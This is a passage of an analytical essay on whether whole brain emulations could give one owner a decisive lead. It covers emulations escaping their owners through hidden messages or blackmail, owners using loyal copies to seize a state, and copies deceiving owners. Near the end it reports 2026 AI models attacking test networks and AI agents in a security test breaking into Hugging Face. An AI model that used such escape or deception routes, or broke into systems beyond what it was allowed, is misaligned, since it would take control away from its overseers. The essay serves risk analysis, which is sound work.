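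In the early case the exponent hardly matters. Ten fast emulations can do 25 person-years of work in six months, which adds only 0.5% to the programme's existing knowledge. Their 1,000 human colleagues do 500 person-years in the same time. Shulman's condition isn't met either, because an early emulation costs far more than a human professional, even allowing for its speed.

Speed also helps the programme because each emulation would have 30 months to think during the six-month lead. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon gives the example of a four-year lead, like that of the United States with the atomic bomb, which becomes four thousand years of thinking time if emulations run a thousand times faster than humans. At five times human speed, it becomes twenty years. Communication delays between processors make a thousandfold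 speed-up very doubtful, and physical experiments would still take as long as they did before.

### Whether fast humans would become superhuman

An emulation running at five times human speed is still a human mind. It could prepare for a meeting much more thoroughly than anyone else, but it would not have ideas beyond human reach. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for warning that AI might improve itself explosively, had a similar first reaction in the comments on Hanson's post, which was that Hanson had described the same world as before, only faster. He put emulations in the "modified-human family" and thought their brains would be hard to modify without superhuman intelligence.

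Shulman thought that numbers and time could make up for this. He asked whether Hanson believed that someone who could study for a hundred years in eight hours, then split into a million copies running a thousand times faster, would be unable to build a superhuman AI within a month. His argument is hard to dismiss with those numbers, but it is much weaker if there are only ten copies running at five times human speed.

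The more direct route to superhuman intelligence is to alter the emulated brain. Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", a program so tangled that any change may break something elsewhere. But she points out that evolution improved brains by trying variations, and that engineers could do the same with copies of an emulation.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes how researchers might give thousands or millions of copies different kinds of training, or change the software to mimic drugs, surgery or genetic differences, then keep the best performers as templates for the next round and delete the rest. Shulman expected most software changes to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill. If it did nothing else for six months, the example programme could run 60,000 one-month trials in the late case, but only 300 in the early case, even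 at five times human speed.

That might be enough to find better training methods, but 300 trials are very few for exploring changes to a brain with more than a hundred trillion synapses. Some of the most valuable changes might also take years to show their effects, as an unusual upbringing does, and running more copies would not shorten that wait.

Making emulations cheaper to run should be much easier than making them smarter. Yudkowsky doubted this, arguing that any technique that could cut an emulation's costs a thousandfold without driving it insane could also upgrade it. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably contain far more detail than it needed, and he seems to be right. Engineers who remove detail can compare the result with the original, but they would have no such reference for a superhuman version. A change that raises its test scores might also alter its loyalties,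 and its makers might not find out until later.

The third step of Bostrom's scenario is therefore the weakest. An emulation might design an AI that can improve itself, but there is little reason to expect it to make its own brain capable of this within six months. The remaining danger comes mainly from large numbers of emulations of ordinary human ability, all working for the same owner.

### Hardware, rivals and stronger AI

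Emulations also depend on machines and electricity that other people control. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly 1,400 with its share of servers, networking and cooling. An early emulation running on 20,000 H100s would use about 28 megawatts, and the whole example programme would use 280 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces. A technician at the substation could stop an attempted takeover by cutting the power. To escape, an emulation would have to find an unmonitored cluster of the same size.

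This protection disappears in the late case. Twenty processors fit into a few cabinets and use about as much power as a dozen kettles, so thousands of buildings could house an emulation. Shulman suggested several ways besides theft to reach those machines. Emulations could create music, books and computer games and sell them online through an ordinary company, without revealing who made them. They could also make anonymous offers to a few dozen billionaires and chief executives with server farms, or blackmail them.

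At $200 an hour, the late programme's 10,000 emulations would earn $2 million an hour, enough to rent a million more processors and run 50,000 more emulations. The project could clearly pay for its own growth, although the price of emulations' work would fall as the supply grew, and emulations doing paid work would have no time for research. The early programme would earn $10,000 an hour on processors that could be rented out for $400,000 an hour.

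Hanson and Shulman also disagreed about whether rivals could copy the leader's method. Hanson argued that humans got so far ahead of chimpanzees because chimpanzees could not pick up human innovations. Farmers and industrialists could not stop their neighbours from learning from them, so their leads were far smaller. Shulman replied that companies and armies often keep secrets for months or longer. The Manhattan Project kept its secrets fairly well from Germany, but much less well from the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with communism. A project could therefore plausibly keep a secret for six months if its staff believe in it.

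Even a rival that stole the full method would need a scanned brain to run. With 16,000 microscopes, a scan takes about a year, so a project that started from nothing when it heard of the first success would be more than a year behind. The rival in the example must have already begun scanning or stolen a saved state.

The last step of Bostrom's scenario, stopping others from becoming emulations, is easier because emulation requires scans. A government that controlled the main makers of microscopes and chips could block exports of both, as governments already do with some chips. This would not stop a rival that already had its scans, but it could keep the number of competitors at two or three.

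Stronger AI could make this scenario irrelevant, and Bostrom assumed from the start that emulation would come first. If AI came first, other governments could use it to watch the emulation programme. An owner might still want emulations for posts that require trust, since a known person's character may be easier to judge than an AI's.

The order could also change during the six-month lead. Salamon argues that if human researchers can design an advanced AI, emulated ones can do it faster. The late programme, with its 5,000 person-years of work, might succeed, which would give its owner a far more powerful tool if he could control it.

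### Takeover by the owners

An emulation that wanted power would start from a weak position. Its owner can pause it, read its files, delete it and restore yesterday's version. If the owner restores an earlier version every morning, the emulation cannot remember a plot unless it hides a message somewhere. It would need an accomplice or an unmonitored connection to the outside before it could use any of its advantages.

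The owner has none of these problems, because he already has the processors, the bank accounts, a legal right to use them, and probably friends in government. Bostrom considered a version of this danger in which a small group controls the first superintelligence, selects its goals and sets up a repressive world government. In her summary of *Superintelligence*, Grace distinguishes the people who work on a project from those who control it. The controlling group could be tiny, with perhaps three directors deciding what an emulation does after a thousand engineers build it.

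A small group usually can't seize power on its own because it needs officers, clerks, prosecutors and guards to carry out its orders. A ruler normally has to keep these people satisfied, which also limits what he can do to everyone else. If he can replace them with emulations, he no longer needs to keep them satisfied.

Shulman explains how a ruler could replace soldiers, officials and police with emulations. The ruler finds one competent, loyal person, saves her emulation in a state that has passed every loyalty test, and uses copies of it to do these jobs. After each copy has worked for a short period, a fresh one from the same saved state replaces it, so none has time to develop doubts. Shulman notes that the same method could enforce a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent totalitarian state.

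Shulman imagined that there might be one such copy for every resident. In the late case a full-time emulation costs $40 an hour, or about $350,000 a year, so no state could afford one per resident. But if software did the routine watching and each emulation handled 1,000 residents, the cost would fall to about $350 per resident a year. A country of 50 million people would then need 50,000 emulations running on a million processors, which would cost about $17.5 billion a year. Many governments already spend more than that on their armed forces.

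Emulations can't carry rifles, maintain power lines or deliver food, so the ruler would still need people or robots to do this work. The more of the army and the economy already runs on machines, the less human cooperation he would need. But the people most likely to stop a coup early are those who see the orders and understand them, and many of them have desk jobs that emulations could do. The late programme could fill 10,000 of those jobs in its first week. The early one could fill ten, which might be enough to run a secret office but not a ministry.

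The ruler does become dependent on one person, because his whole administration now consists of her copies. If she finds an order intolerable, every copy started from that saved state may refuse it. He could go back to an earlier state, or try different explanations on different copies until one agreed. Hanson doubted that projects seeking profit would choose people loyal enough for this, and he is probably right about companies, but a security service would give loyalty much more weight.

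Taking over one state would still leave the others. Shulman admitted that a foreign attack on a state run by emulations would mean nuclear war, as it would today. An attack by that state on another nuclear power would too. To dominate the world, the leader would have to disarm the other nuclear powers, persuade them to submit, or outgrow them so completely that their weapons no longer mattered. Six months is very little time for any of these unless capacity doubles every few weeks.

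Rivals may also act before an emulation project succeeds. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligent AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it makes war between great powers more likely. The same reasoning applies to an emulation programme that other governments expect to become unbeatable.

The people who own a country's emulations are therefore more likely to take over that country than an emulation is to take over the world. In the early case, neither takeover looks feasible within six months. In the late case, a government with a loyal original and a largely automated army could plausibly make itself impossible to remove from within.

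### Signs that a lead is becoming decisive

The most informative comparison is between a programme's lead and the time it takes to double its capacity. A programme that is six months ahead and doubles its capacity once a year has only a commercial advantage. If it doubles every month, other governments should worry, and if each doubling also takes less time than the one before, they may have only weeks to respond. Outsiders could estimate part of this from chip purchases and electricity use, but they would not see improvements in software efficiency.

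Another warning sign is that only one project has emulations and each costs less than a skilled worker. A normal company would start selling at that point. If the project instead keeps all its emulations for its own research, or if a government takes it over and gives it a large share of the country's data centres, Shulman's scenario has begun. Restrictions on scanning equipment would be further evidence of this, particularly if the project had asked for them.

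The clearest sign of a coup by the owners would be that they no longer needed human employees in jobs where those employees could refuse to cooperate. Emulations might hold the passwords, approve changes to their own software, and pass orders to police or military machines without a human in between. One test is whether the programme, and the ministries it serves, would still function if their human staff walked out. An inspector would have to work inside the programme to find out, because electricity use would not show whether 10,000 emulations were checking software or running a police force.

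## Test whether copies of one person would act as one

In the late case of the invented example, the programme runs 10,000 emulations, of which 8,000 are copies of one engineer. The programme contains about 1.5 effective parties if each lineage acts as one, and 10,000 if every emulation acts for itself. The 8,000 copies could staff a coup if they agreed about everything important, but if each wanted something different, they would need managers, contracts and police, just as 8,000 different people would.

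Copies could also be united without being loyal to their owner. If they united against him, they would be more dangerous to him than copies that quarrelled with one another.

### How a united lineage would make money

Shulman's 2010 paper on superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members accept being deleted to serve the group's aims, begins with productivity. People work much worse when tired, distracted or bored, and not at all when asleep. Shulman suggests saving an emulation regularly, finding the saved state in which it works best, and starting a copy from that state for each short task. When the copy finishes, the owner deletes it and gives its processors to a fresh one. If a job needs preparation, one copy prepares, and the owner saves it and starts later copies from that state. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an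 hour.

As an invented example, suppose the engineer works eight hours a day and gets twice as much done in her best hour as in an average one. Copies that repeat her best hour around the clock do 48 average hours of work a day, six times as much as one ordinary copy on the same processors. If each copy spends 15 minutes reading its instructions, the gain falls to 4.5 times. With 8,000 copies running at a time, the owner would delete 192,000 emulations a day, or about 35 million in six months. An emulation that objected to being deleted would have good reason to spend its hour looking for a way to escape.

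The mass trials of training methods would also depend on deletion. Some successful methods would work on anybody, and rivals could buy or steal them. Others would depend on peculiarities of the engineer's brain and help only her copies. Shulman argues that the larger the share of useful discoveries that help only one person's copies, the further ahead a united lineage would get.

Such a lineage could also keep its wages high. An improved emulation that cared only about its own copies might multiply until wages fell to the cost of hardware. Members of a superorganism could agree to limit their numbers and spend the profit on more research, without needing patents or courts to enforce the agreement.

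Copies of one person would act as one only if they wanted the same things. Shulman proposes testing this with long psychological examinations, staged temptations and direct observation of the running software. Copies from one saved state start with the same motives, so testers could learn a lot about the rest by examining a few. The copies would also agree to regular resets, so that experience had no time to change their values.

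Shulman concludes that emulations would make a singleton easier to form than people might expect. A state staffed by copies of one loyal person would have no factions, and rival lineages could enforce treaties through joint teams of inspectors. He thinks this raises the risk of a singleton with bad values but lowers the risk of unrestrained competition.

### Hanson's objections

Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, rejecting most of the two arguments he found in the paper. The general argument is that evolution favours large groups with shared values because they benefit from coordination, and the specific one is that emulations can share values unusually easily.

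Hanson objected to the general argument, pointing out that successful systems share values closely on small scales and much less on large ones. Values are more alike among the parts of one brain than among the members of a family, and more alike within a firm than within a nation. He thought Shulman seemed to imagine a mind's values as a small file that can be copied effortlessly into every part of a large system. But values may be tangled up with everything else a mind has learned, so parts that adapt to different circumstances may also develop different values. Finding and correcting these differences could take a lot of effort. Shared values also don't guarantee good coordination. Even if more sharing were worth the effort and groups became somewhat larger than today's, Hanson saw no reason for them to grow to the size of a civilisation.

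His most damaging specific objection is that if every copy is a brief offshoot of one central emulation, resets erase most of what the copies learn on the job. Copies that have adapted to different tasks may be impossible to merge into one mind with all their skills. The owner could choose the best all-rounder as the template, but that copy might be worse at each task than the specialist for that task.

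Hanson also doubted that testing for loyalty would come without a trade-off. Genetic and cultural evolution have already shaped people to work in loyal teams, so making a mind more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

Finally, he thought that property, contracts and trade could achieve most of the gains that Shulman attributed to shared values. Before being copied, an emulation could agree to the terms of the copy's life, including that the copy would be ended when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Farmers have long faced the threat of starvation under similar rules. Emulations would need property rights anyway to stop other lineages from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules between copies of one person would cost little more.

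He did concede that because training is expensive, all the workers in some range of jobs would probably be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and that these copies would find it a bit easier to coordinate.

The case for working from a peak state still holds despite these objections, since Hanson's contracts would permit it too. But contracts only weakly restrain a copy that is about to be deleted. People usually keep agreements because they have something to lose afterwards, and a copy with ten minutes left has very little. The owner can lock down the copy's computer but can't easily stop it from doing its last task badly. A copy that actually accepts its deletion is cheaper to employ, so the advantage Shulman describes remains, though it is smaller than he suggests.

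A modest form of loyalty testing is also still useful. Hanson's point about mental agility applies to an owner who tries to breed or edit people into something more loyal than any human. An owner who simply picks a loyal person to scan loses only the extra talent of the best disloyal candidate. Because scans cost billions of dollars, he will have few scanned people to choose from, so he has to do most of this selection before scanning, using the ordinary methods of a security service.

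Hanson is most convincing about the last step, from united lineages to a world that acts as one. But he was considering where evolution would end up, whereas a takeover needs only a group that stays together while its lead lasts, which is six months in the example.

### Bostrom on management costs

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains why organisations run by humans do not grow until one of them owns everything. Larger organisations benefit from economies of scale, but they also have more bureaucracy, more employees whose interests differ from the organisation's, and more difficulty keeping trade secrets. The parts of an AI system need not have preferences of their own, so an AI project might grow larger than any human firm and leak fewer secrets.

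Copies of a person fall somewhere between employees and parts of a machine, because each has preferences but all begin with the same ones. The managers of a programme of 8,000 copies would have less reason to worry that one of them was falsifying her expenses or selling the source code to the rival, provided the original would not have done so.

The copies would still not know what the others were doing. If each wrote one page of notes a day, nobody could read all 8,000 pages, and copies would sometimes duplicate work or change the same piece of software in incompatible ways. They would also share the engineer's blind spots, so a copy checking another's work would be likely to miss the same mistakes. The lineage would therefore need less supervision but catch fewer errors, which is a reason for an owner to keep the other two originals.

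### Merging minds

Hanson assumed that copies could not easily pool what they had learned, but *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) describes a way they might. The two halves of a human brain are joined by 200 to 250 million nerve fibres. When surgeons cut these fibres, each half behaves in some ways like a separate mind with its own knowledge and attention. Sotala and Valpola propose reversing this by making enough connections between two brains that whatever one can consciously recall becomes available to the other. Living brains would probably need millions of connections, far more than existing implants provide, but connecting two emulations on the same computer would be a programming problem.

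They expect merging to help with two common problems in groups. In a large group, members are tempted to do less and let others carry the work, and none can be sure that the rest are sincere. Merged minds would want the same thing and could check one another's commitment from the inside.

Merging minds faces substantial obstacles. A merged mind might not stay sane. People may refuse to merge because they think they would cease to exist, or because they have secrets to protect. Two minds that share a goal may find that they understood it differently. Sotala and Valpola give the example of two communists who merge and then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. An enemy could also build a flawed mind in order to get it accepted into a group.

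Copies of the engineer that diverged last week would avoid some of these problems and are probably the easiest minds to merge, since they share nearly all their memories and their neurons use nearly the same code. Even so, Sotala and Valpola expect that a brain joined to an artificial extension would need at least days, and more likely months or years, to learn what the extension's signals meant. They also raise the possibility of transferring skills and memories without the accompanying desires. That would answer Hanson's objection almost completely, because a copy could be reset and still receive what its predecessors had learned. Nobody knows whether a brain stores skills and memories separately enough from desires for this to work, and an owner with a six-month lead could not count on finding out in time.

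### Why copies might fall out

Shulman's January 2010 Oxford talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, compared groups of related programs with the social insects. The comparison leaves out an important factor, the temptation for a copy to start a new population. Most worker ants cannot found a colony, but in the late case any copy that gets hold of its own file and twenty processors can.

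Different experiences alone would make copies diverge. One might spend a year designing software while another watched prisoners, and they would come to know different people and defend different decisions. Generosity between them may also fade, because a copy who gives something up to help another remembers the sacrifice but not the benefit. After hundreds of such occasions, an engineer who approves of helping her copies in principle may still learn to stop offering. She might continue to trust them in a bargain long after that.

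Family and property would probably also cause conflict. After the original's death, 8,000 emulations remember marrying the same man and raising the same children. If her estate is worth $2 million, an equal division gives each copy $250. If her husband spent one evening with each copy, he would need almost 22 years. Any arrangement that recognises one copy as the wife and mother gives the other 7,999 a grievance, and a copy started from a state saved before the scan became public might not remember agreeing to it. An owner could avoid much of this by scanning someone with few ties, or by making her settle these matters before the first copy starts.

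The law might also hold lineages together. *Superintelligence 18* summarises the part of Bostrom's book about life among emulations. Some of its readers proposed treating all the copies of one person as a single citizen, with one vote and joint responsibility for crimes, and letting the copies decide how to govern themselves. Another reader asked how the law would distinguish a copy that the group may delete from one that has a right to leave. The proposals included an annual quota of departures, tied to economic growth, and a right for each group to divide in two every so many years.

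Punishing copies jointly would give them a reason to watch one another. But a quota would make them compete for places, and a fixed date for dividing would give every faction a deadline to organise for.

### Whether copies would accept deletion

Most of Shulman's advantages depend on members being willing to do what most people would call dying. He bases this willingness partly on the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that what matters in survival is psychological. Parfit called what matters Relation R. It consists of direct psychological links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and overlapping chains of strong links that stretch over a lifetime. On this view, a person whose body is destroyed has not lost what matters if someone with the right links to her continues to live.

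The usual test case is a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere out of new matter. *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2014) reports a 2009 survey of philosophers at 99 leading departments, mostly in English-speaking countries. Of the 931 who replied, 36.2% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31.1% accepted or leaned towards the view that she dies. The other 32.7% gave some other answer or none. Those who chose survival tended to hold a psychological view of personal identity.

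When the survey was repeated in 2020 with a wider group of philosophers, 35.2% chose survival and 40.1% chose death. Among those who took a side, support for survival was 54% in 2009 and 47% in 2020, although much of the difference may come from the change in who answered. The 2020 survey also asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation; 27.5% thought the person would survive, and 54.2% thought she would die.

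An owner needs only one suitable original, so these numbers are less discouraging for him than they look. Anyone who volunteers to have her brain cut up and emulated is fairly likely to expect to survive it, unless she is already dying or is acting for a cause.

A more serious difficulty is that the teletransporter preserves the traveller's memories up to the last moment, whereas a copy that works for a day before its owner deletes it leaves no one who remembers that day. The fresh copy that replaces it continues the person who existed that morning, and in Parfit's terms neither copy is a later stage of the other. Shulman recognises that the survey question does not cover this case, but suggests that people who care about psychological similarity might regard the loss as no worse than waking up with no memory of a drunken night. That is plausible when the copy has run for an hour or a day,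 but much less so when it has run for three years and has new friends and unfinished work.

Other motives could also lead copies to act as one. A soldier who would die for her country might be willing to do so many times over, if another copy could take up her commitments. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future might want its copies to care about one another. If it expects to become two copies and cares equally about both, then by its present standards both will do better if each values the other as much as itself.

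A reader of *Superintelligence 18* pointed out that some egoists would agree to be copied with almost no guarantees about how the copy would live, because they would not regard it as themselves. Their consent would be easy to get, but they would be terrible founders for a lineage, because every copy would inherit their indifference to other copies, and a copy about to be deleted would feel nothing for those that carried on.

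### How long to let a copy run

The owner has to decide how much a copy may learn before he replaces it. Suppose that a copy left running has a 1% chance per year of turning against the rest of its lineage. The figure is invented, and halving it would halve the short-run numbers below. For 8,000 copies at human speed, it gives:

| Time before each copy is replaced | Copies expected to have turned by then | What a copy can learn |
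|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.01 | Its instructions |
| One day | 0.2 | The details of one task |
| Three months | 20 | A large piece of software |
| Three years | 240 | A new profession |

If copies were reset daily, a copy would rebel about once every four and a half days and would be gone by the next morning. If they ran for three months, about twenty would have rebelled by the end, and some would have had weeks to find one another. That is only 0.25% of the 8,000 copies, which most organisations could tolerate unless those twenty held important passwords.

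Running copies faster would not change the number of rebels much, but it would raise their share. At human speed, 40 of the engineer's 8,000 copies would rebel during the six-month lead, or 0.5%. At ten times human speed, the same processors would run 800 copies, each of which would live through five years in those six months. About 39 of them would rebel, or nearly 5%.

A sensible owner would probably combine short and long runs. He could divide the 8,000 into twenty teams of 400, each with its own speciality, and reset most of them every day. One trainee in each team would run for three months, take the loyalty tests, and then become the template for the other 399. Only twenty copies would run long enough to drift, so the chance that any of them had become disloyal by the end of the three months would be about 5%. This also answers much of Hanson's objection, since the lineage keeps twenty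 sets of specialised skills instead of one average set.

The drawback is that if one disloyal trainee passes the tests, the owner replaces a whole team with disloyal copies in an afternoon. The teams would also diverge, because each new template builds on the one before. If they stopped cooperating altogether, the programme would go from 1.5 effective parties to about 19, still counting the other two lineages as one party each.

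Copies of one person are unlikely to become enemies within six months at human speed. Colleagues with twenty different specialities don't usually do so, and the copies would also share a childhood. Conflict becomes much more plausible over ten or twenty years, and Hanson's comparison with firms and nations is then a better guide than Shulman's superorganism. Copies are therefore more likely to be united while a takeover is possible than during a long competition afterwards.

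The calculation's weakest assumption is that each copy turns disloyal independently. All 8,000 might turn disloyal at once in response to the same order. Resets don't prevent this, because tomorrow's copies will react the same way to the same order. They also don't remove a grudge that was already in the saved state and that the tests missed.

### Signs that a lineage is splitting

The owner could look for a split directly, by giving the same questions and the same staged choices to copies that had run for a day, a month and a year. These observations would suggest that one was under way:

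- Copies ask to postpone their resets, and the requests become more common the longer they have been running.
- Offered a choice between a benefit for themselves and a larger one for another copy, they choose their own more often than fresh copies do.
- Teams write notes that other teams can't read, or report rule-breaking only when another team is responsible.
- Each team asks for more processors than its work requires and objects when the owner moves some elsewhere.
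- Copies want written contracts with one another and someone from outside the lineage to settle disputes.
- Several copies claim the original's name, money or family after having agreed to share them or give them up.

Requests for contracts would not be alarming by themselves. Hanson expects emulations to use them, and a lineage whose copies trade peacefully with one another could remain productive for a long time. But it could no longer staff a secret police force free of informers.

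If the owner sees none of these signs, the engineer's copies may be loyal to him, or they may have agreed to deceive him. Her copies would be poor judges of this, since they might be part of the agreement. He would do better to ask the 2,000 emulations of the other two originals, and to prevent her copies from controlling those emulations' resets and saved states.

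## Test whether computers running emulations can be kept from thieves

Thieves, as well as the engineer's copies, might want to get at the other emulations' saved states. The rival that is six months behind could steal them to skip its remaining work, and criminals could put stolen emulations to work or hold them for ransom. A thief might instead take over processors to run copies of his own.

Eckersley and Sandberg argued that the danger of emulation depends on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce property rights in CPU cycles, which means deciding what runs on their processors. If processor time is easy to steal, they think emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between states. They tentatively favoured the view that owners can keep their computers secure.

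A contributor to the forum of Orion's Arm, a collaborative science-fiction project, mentions in *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the paper includes a scenario called "The Attacker Always Wins". Taken literally, that name describes a world in which no owner can keep a determined thief out for long. Nobody there could count on having the same number of emulations next month, and no government could tell how many its enemies had.

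*Computing Under Occupation*, a computer security paper, similarly assumes that attacks on ordinary computers improve faster than defences, and that organised groups end up controlling a large share of all computers. It examines whether defenders could make hijacked computers less profitable instead of adding more protection. Emulation would make them more profitable, because a hijacked computer could run an emulation of a skilled worker.

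### What a thief would gain

Criminals have long rented out botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Dutch prosecutors believed that one operator, Avanesov, made up to $139,000 a month by renting and selling his botnet to spammers, according to Schneier on Security's *Maps Showing Spread of ZeroAccess Botnet*. In the late case of the invented example, one emulation runs on 20 processors. If it worked around the clock at $200 an hour, it would earn about $146,000 a month, so 20 stolen processors could bring in as much as Avanesov's whole spam business.

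In the early case this kind of theft makes no commercial sense, because an emulation earns far less than its processors would rent for.

The money at stake may be a smaller problem than further break-ins, because stolen processors can run emulated programmers who break into other machines. In the late case, a thief with 1% of the world's roughly 40 million processors could run 20,000 emulations, about the population of a small town.

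Erasing a data centre could also amount to mass killing. If an attacker wipes the machines that hold 10,000 emulations and nobody has other copies, whatever set those emulations apart from their originals' older saved states is lost. Offline backups from the night before would limit the loss to a day of experience per emulation, or about 27 years in total, but each backup is another file that somebody could steal.

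A thief who copies an emulation's saved state holds a captive, and the owner might never notice because his own file is still there. The thief can start the engineer in a simulated office, let her believe it is an ordinary working morning, and ask her for passwords. He can also test forged messages from her employer on spare copies, then send the most convincing one to the 8,000 copies still at work. Changing the passwords would not protect the working copies from these messages, because they would still find the same things convincing unless the owner altered them or replaced them with copies of a different original. Paying a ransom would not help much either, since the thief could keep a copy.

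### When theft spreads

Hijacked computers can be used to hijack others, much as infected people infect others, so a standard model of infection gives a rough idea of when theft would get out of hand. It is only an illustration, and all the rates are invented. Let *x* be the share of the world's processors that thieves control. While nearly all targets are still free, each stolen processor leads to *b* more thefts a month. Owners win stolen processors back at a rate of *r* a month, so a processor stays stolen for 1/*r* months on average. Then

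d*x*/d*t* = *bx*(1 − *x*) − *rx*

If thieves start with 1% of all processors, the results are:

| Thefts per stolen processor per month (*b*) | Recovery rate per month (*r*) | Stolen after six months | Stolen in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80% | All |
| 1 | 0.5 | 15% | Half |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5% | None |

If owners recover nothing, thieves hold half of all processors after 4.6 months. Theft dies out when *r* is greater than *b*, because owners then recover the average stolen processor before it leads to another theft. Otherwise, the stolen share settles at 1 − *r*/*b*.

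Owners therefore don't need perfect protection. If each stolen processor leads to one more theft a month, owners only need to find and clean them in less than a month on average. If each leads to one more theft a day, the average must be less than a day.

With emulations, *b* would probably not stay constant, because thieves could use stolen processors to run programmers who look for new ways in. Suppose *b* starts at 0.4 and rises steadily with the thieves' share, reaching 2.4 if they hold everything, while *r* stays at 0.5. Thieves with less than about 7% of all processors then lose them, while those with more end up with about 73%. Computers might therefore look safe for years while small thefts kept failing, until a flaw in a widely used product let a thief take 10% of all processors in a weekend. Owners could also run emulated programmers, which would raise *r*, and at first they would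 have many more than the thieves.

The model treats all processors as alike and equally exposed, which they are not. It also leaves out the theft of files, which has no recovery rate because an owner can't take back a saved state the way he can take back a processor by wiping it.

### How much a thief has to take

In the early case, a thief needs about 20,000 processors in one place with fast links between them. Schneier on Security also mentions the Mariposa botnet, which had 13 million computers, but a botnet like that would be useless for running an early emulation because its machines are scattered. The reference model used earlier takes 10,000 steps to simulate one second of thought. If the machines had to wait 50 milliseconds at each step for messages to cross an ocean, that second would take more than eight minutes. Exchanging signals only once per simulated millisecond would cut this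 to 50 seconds, which is still far too slow.

To run an early emulation, a thief would have to hijack a large cluster, and the cluster's owner would notice. The emulation would fill the memory of every processor it used, whereas spam software takes only a little of each computer's time and can go unnoticed for months. If a thief took 20,000 processors from the example programme, a tenth of its hardware, one of its ten emulations would stop.

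In the late case, a thief needs only 20 linked processors to run an emulation, or 0.01% of what the programme owns. If he quietly took small groups of processors from many owners until he had 40,000, or 0.1% of the world's total, he could run 2,000 emulations. In the early case, the same 40,000 processors would run two emulations, and only if they were all in one or two buildings.

Copying a saved state is also slow at first. The memory of 20,000 processors with 80 gigabytes each holds 1.6 petabytes, which would take 15 days to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If the owner limited all outgoing traffic to one gigabit a second, it would take nearly five months, most of the programme's lead. An employee might get the file out faster by carrying it in suitcases, since it would fit on 54 hard drives of 30 terabytes each. The file's size might still slow thieves after emulations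 stop needing large clusters, because chips with more memory reduce the number of processors an emulation needs but not the size of its file.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points out that a scan is useless without a working model, so a thief also needs the software to run it. An owner can store the scans and the software separately, but any machine running an emulation must hold both, so someone who breaks into a working cluster can take both.

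The most likely thief in the early case is therefore a government or large company that already has a cluster and would need to steal only a saved state and the software. With these, it could catch up in about two weeks. Without them, it would take six months, or more than a year if it had not begun scanning.

### Break-ins by AI in 2026

Software has become much better at breaking into computers since Eckersley and Sandberg wrote. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break into simulated networks, called cyber ranges, without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a simulated network of a small, weakly defended company. The attack had 32 steps, and the model succeeded in six out of ten attempts, according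 to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

AISI then spent five months building a much better protected network, called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, had failed every time. A typical run by the newest model took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

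The test was easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks, and no human defenders were watching the network. A misconfigured router also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

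The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI nevertheless regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because the models did original security research of a kind AISI had not seen before.

In September, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach "Critical" cyber capability. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that, with suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in several well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a human directing each step. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that Astra's success rate on hard challenges was 39%, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

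There have also been real attacks. In July, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

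The spread model requires thieves to keep the computers they break into. AISI has tested whether AI models can copy themselves to other computers. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported in December 2025 that the success rate had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, but that models still had trouble getting into new computing resources and keeping their access. These results predate all the 2026 models, which may have less trouble doing so.

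Restricting access to the best models will not keep these abilities from criminals for long. AISI found in 2026 that models anyone can download performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Haigh expects downloadable models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

Attackers therefore seem able to defeat the protection that many organisations have now, but nobody has tested whether they could defeat what a careful emulation programme could afford.

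### AI agents and emulated people

An emulation of a security expert would be only as skilled as the expert, at least at first. Running one for 15.4 hours at human speed would cost about $620,000 in the early case and about $620 in the late case, compared with $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy. Even if the emulation could break in just as quickly, a thief with access to such an AI model would have little reason to use an emulation.

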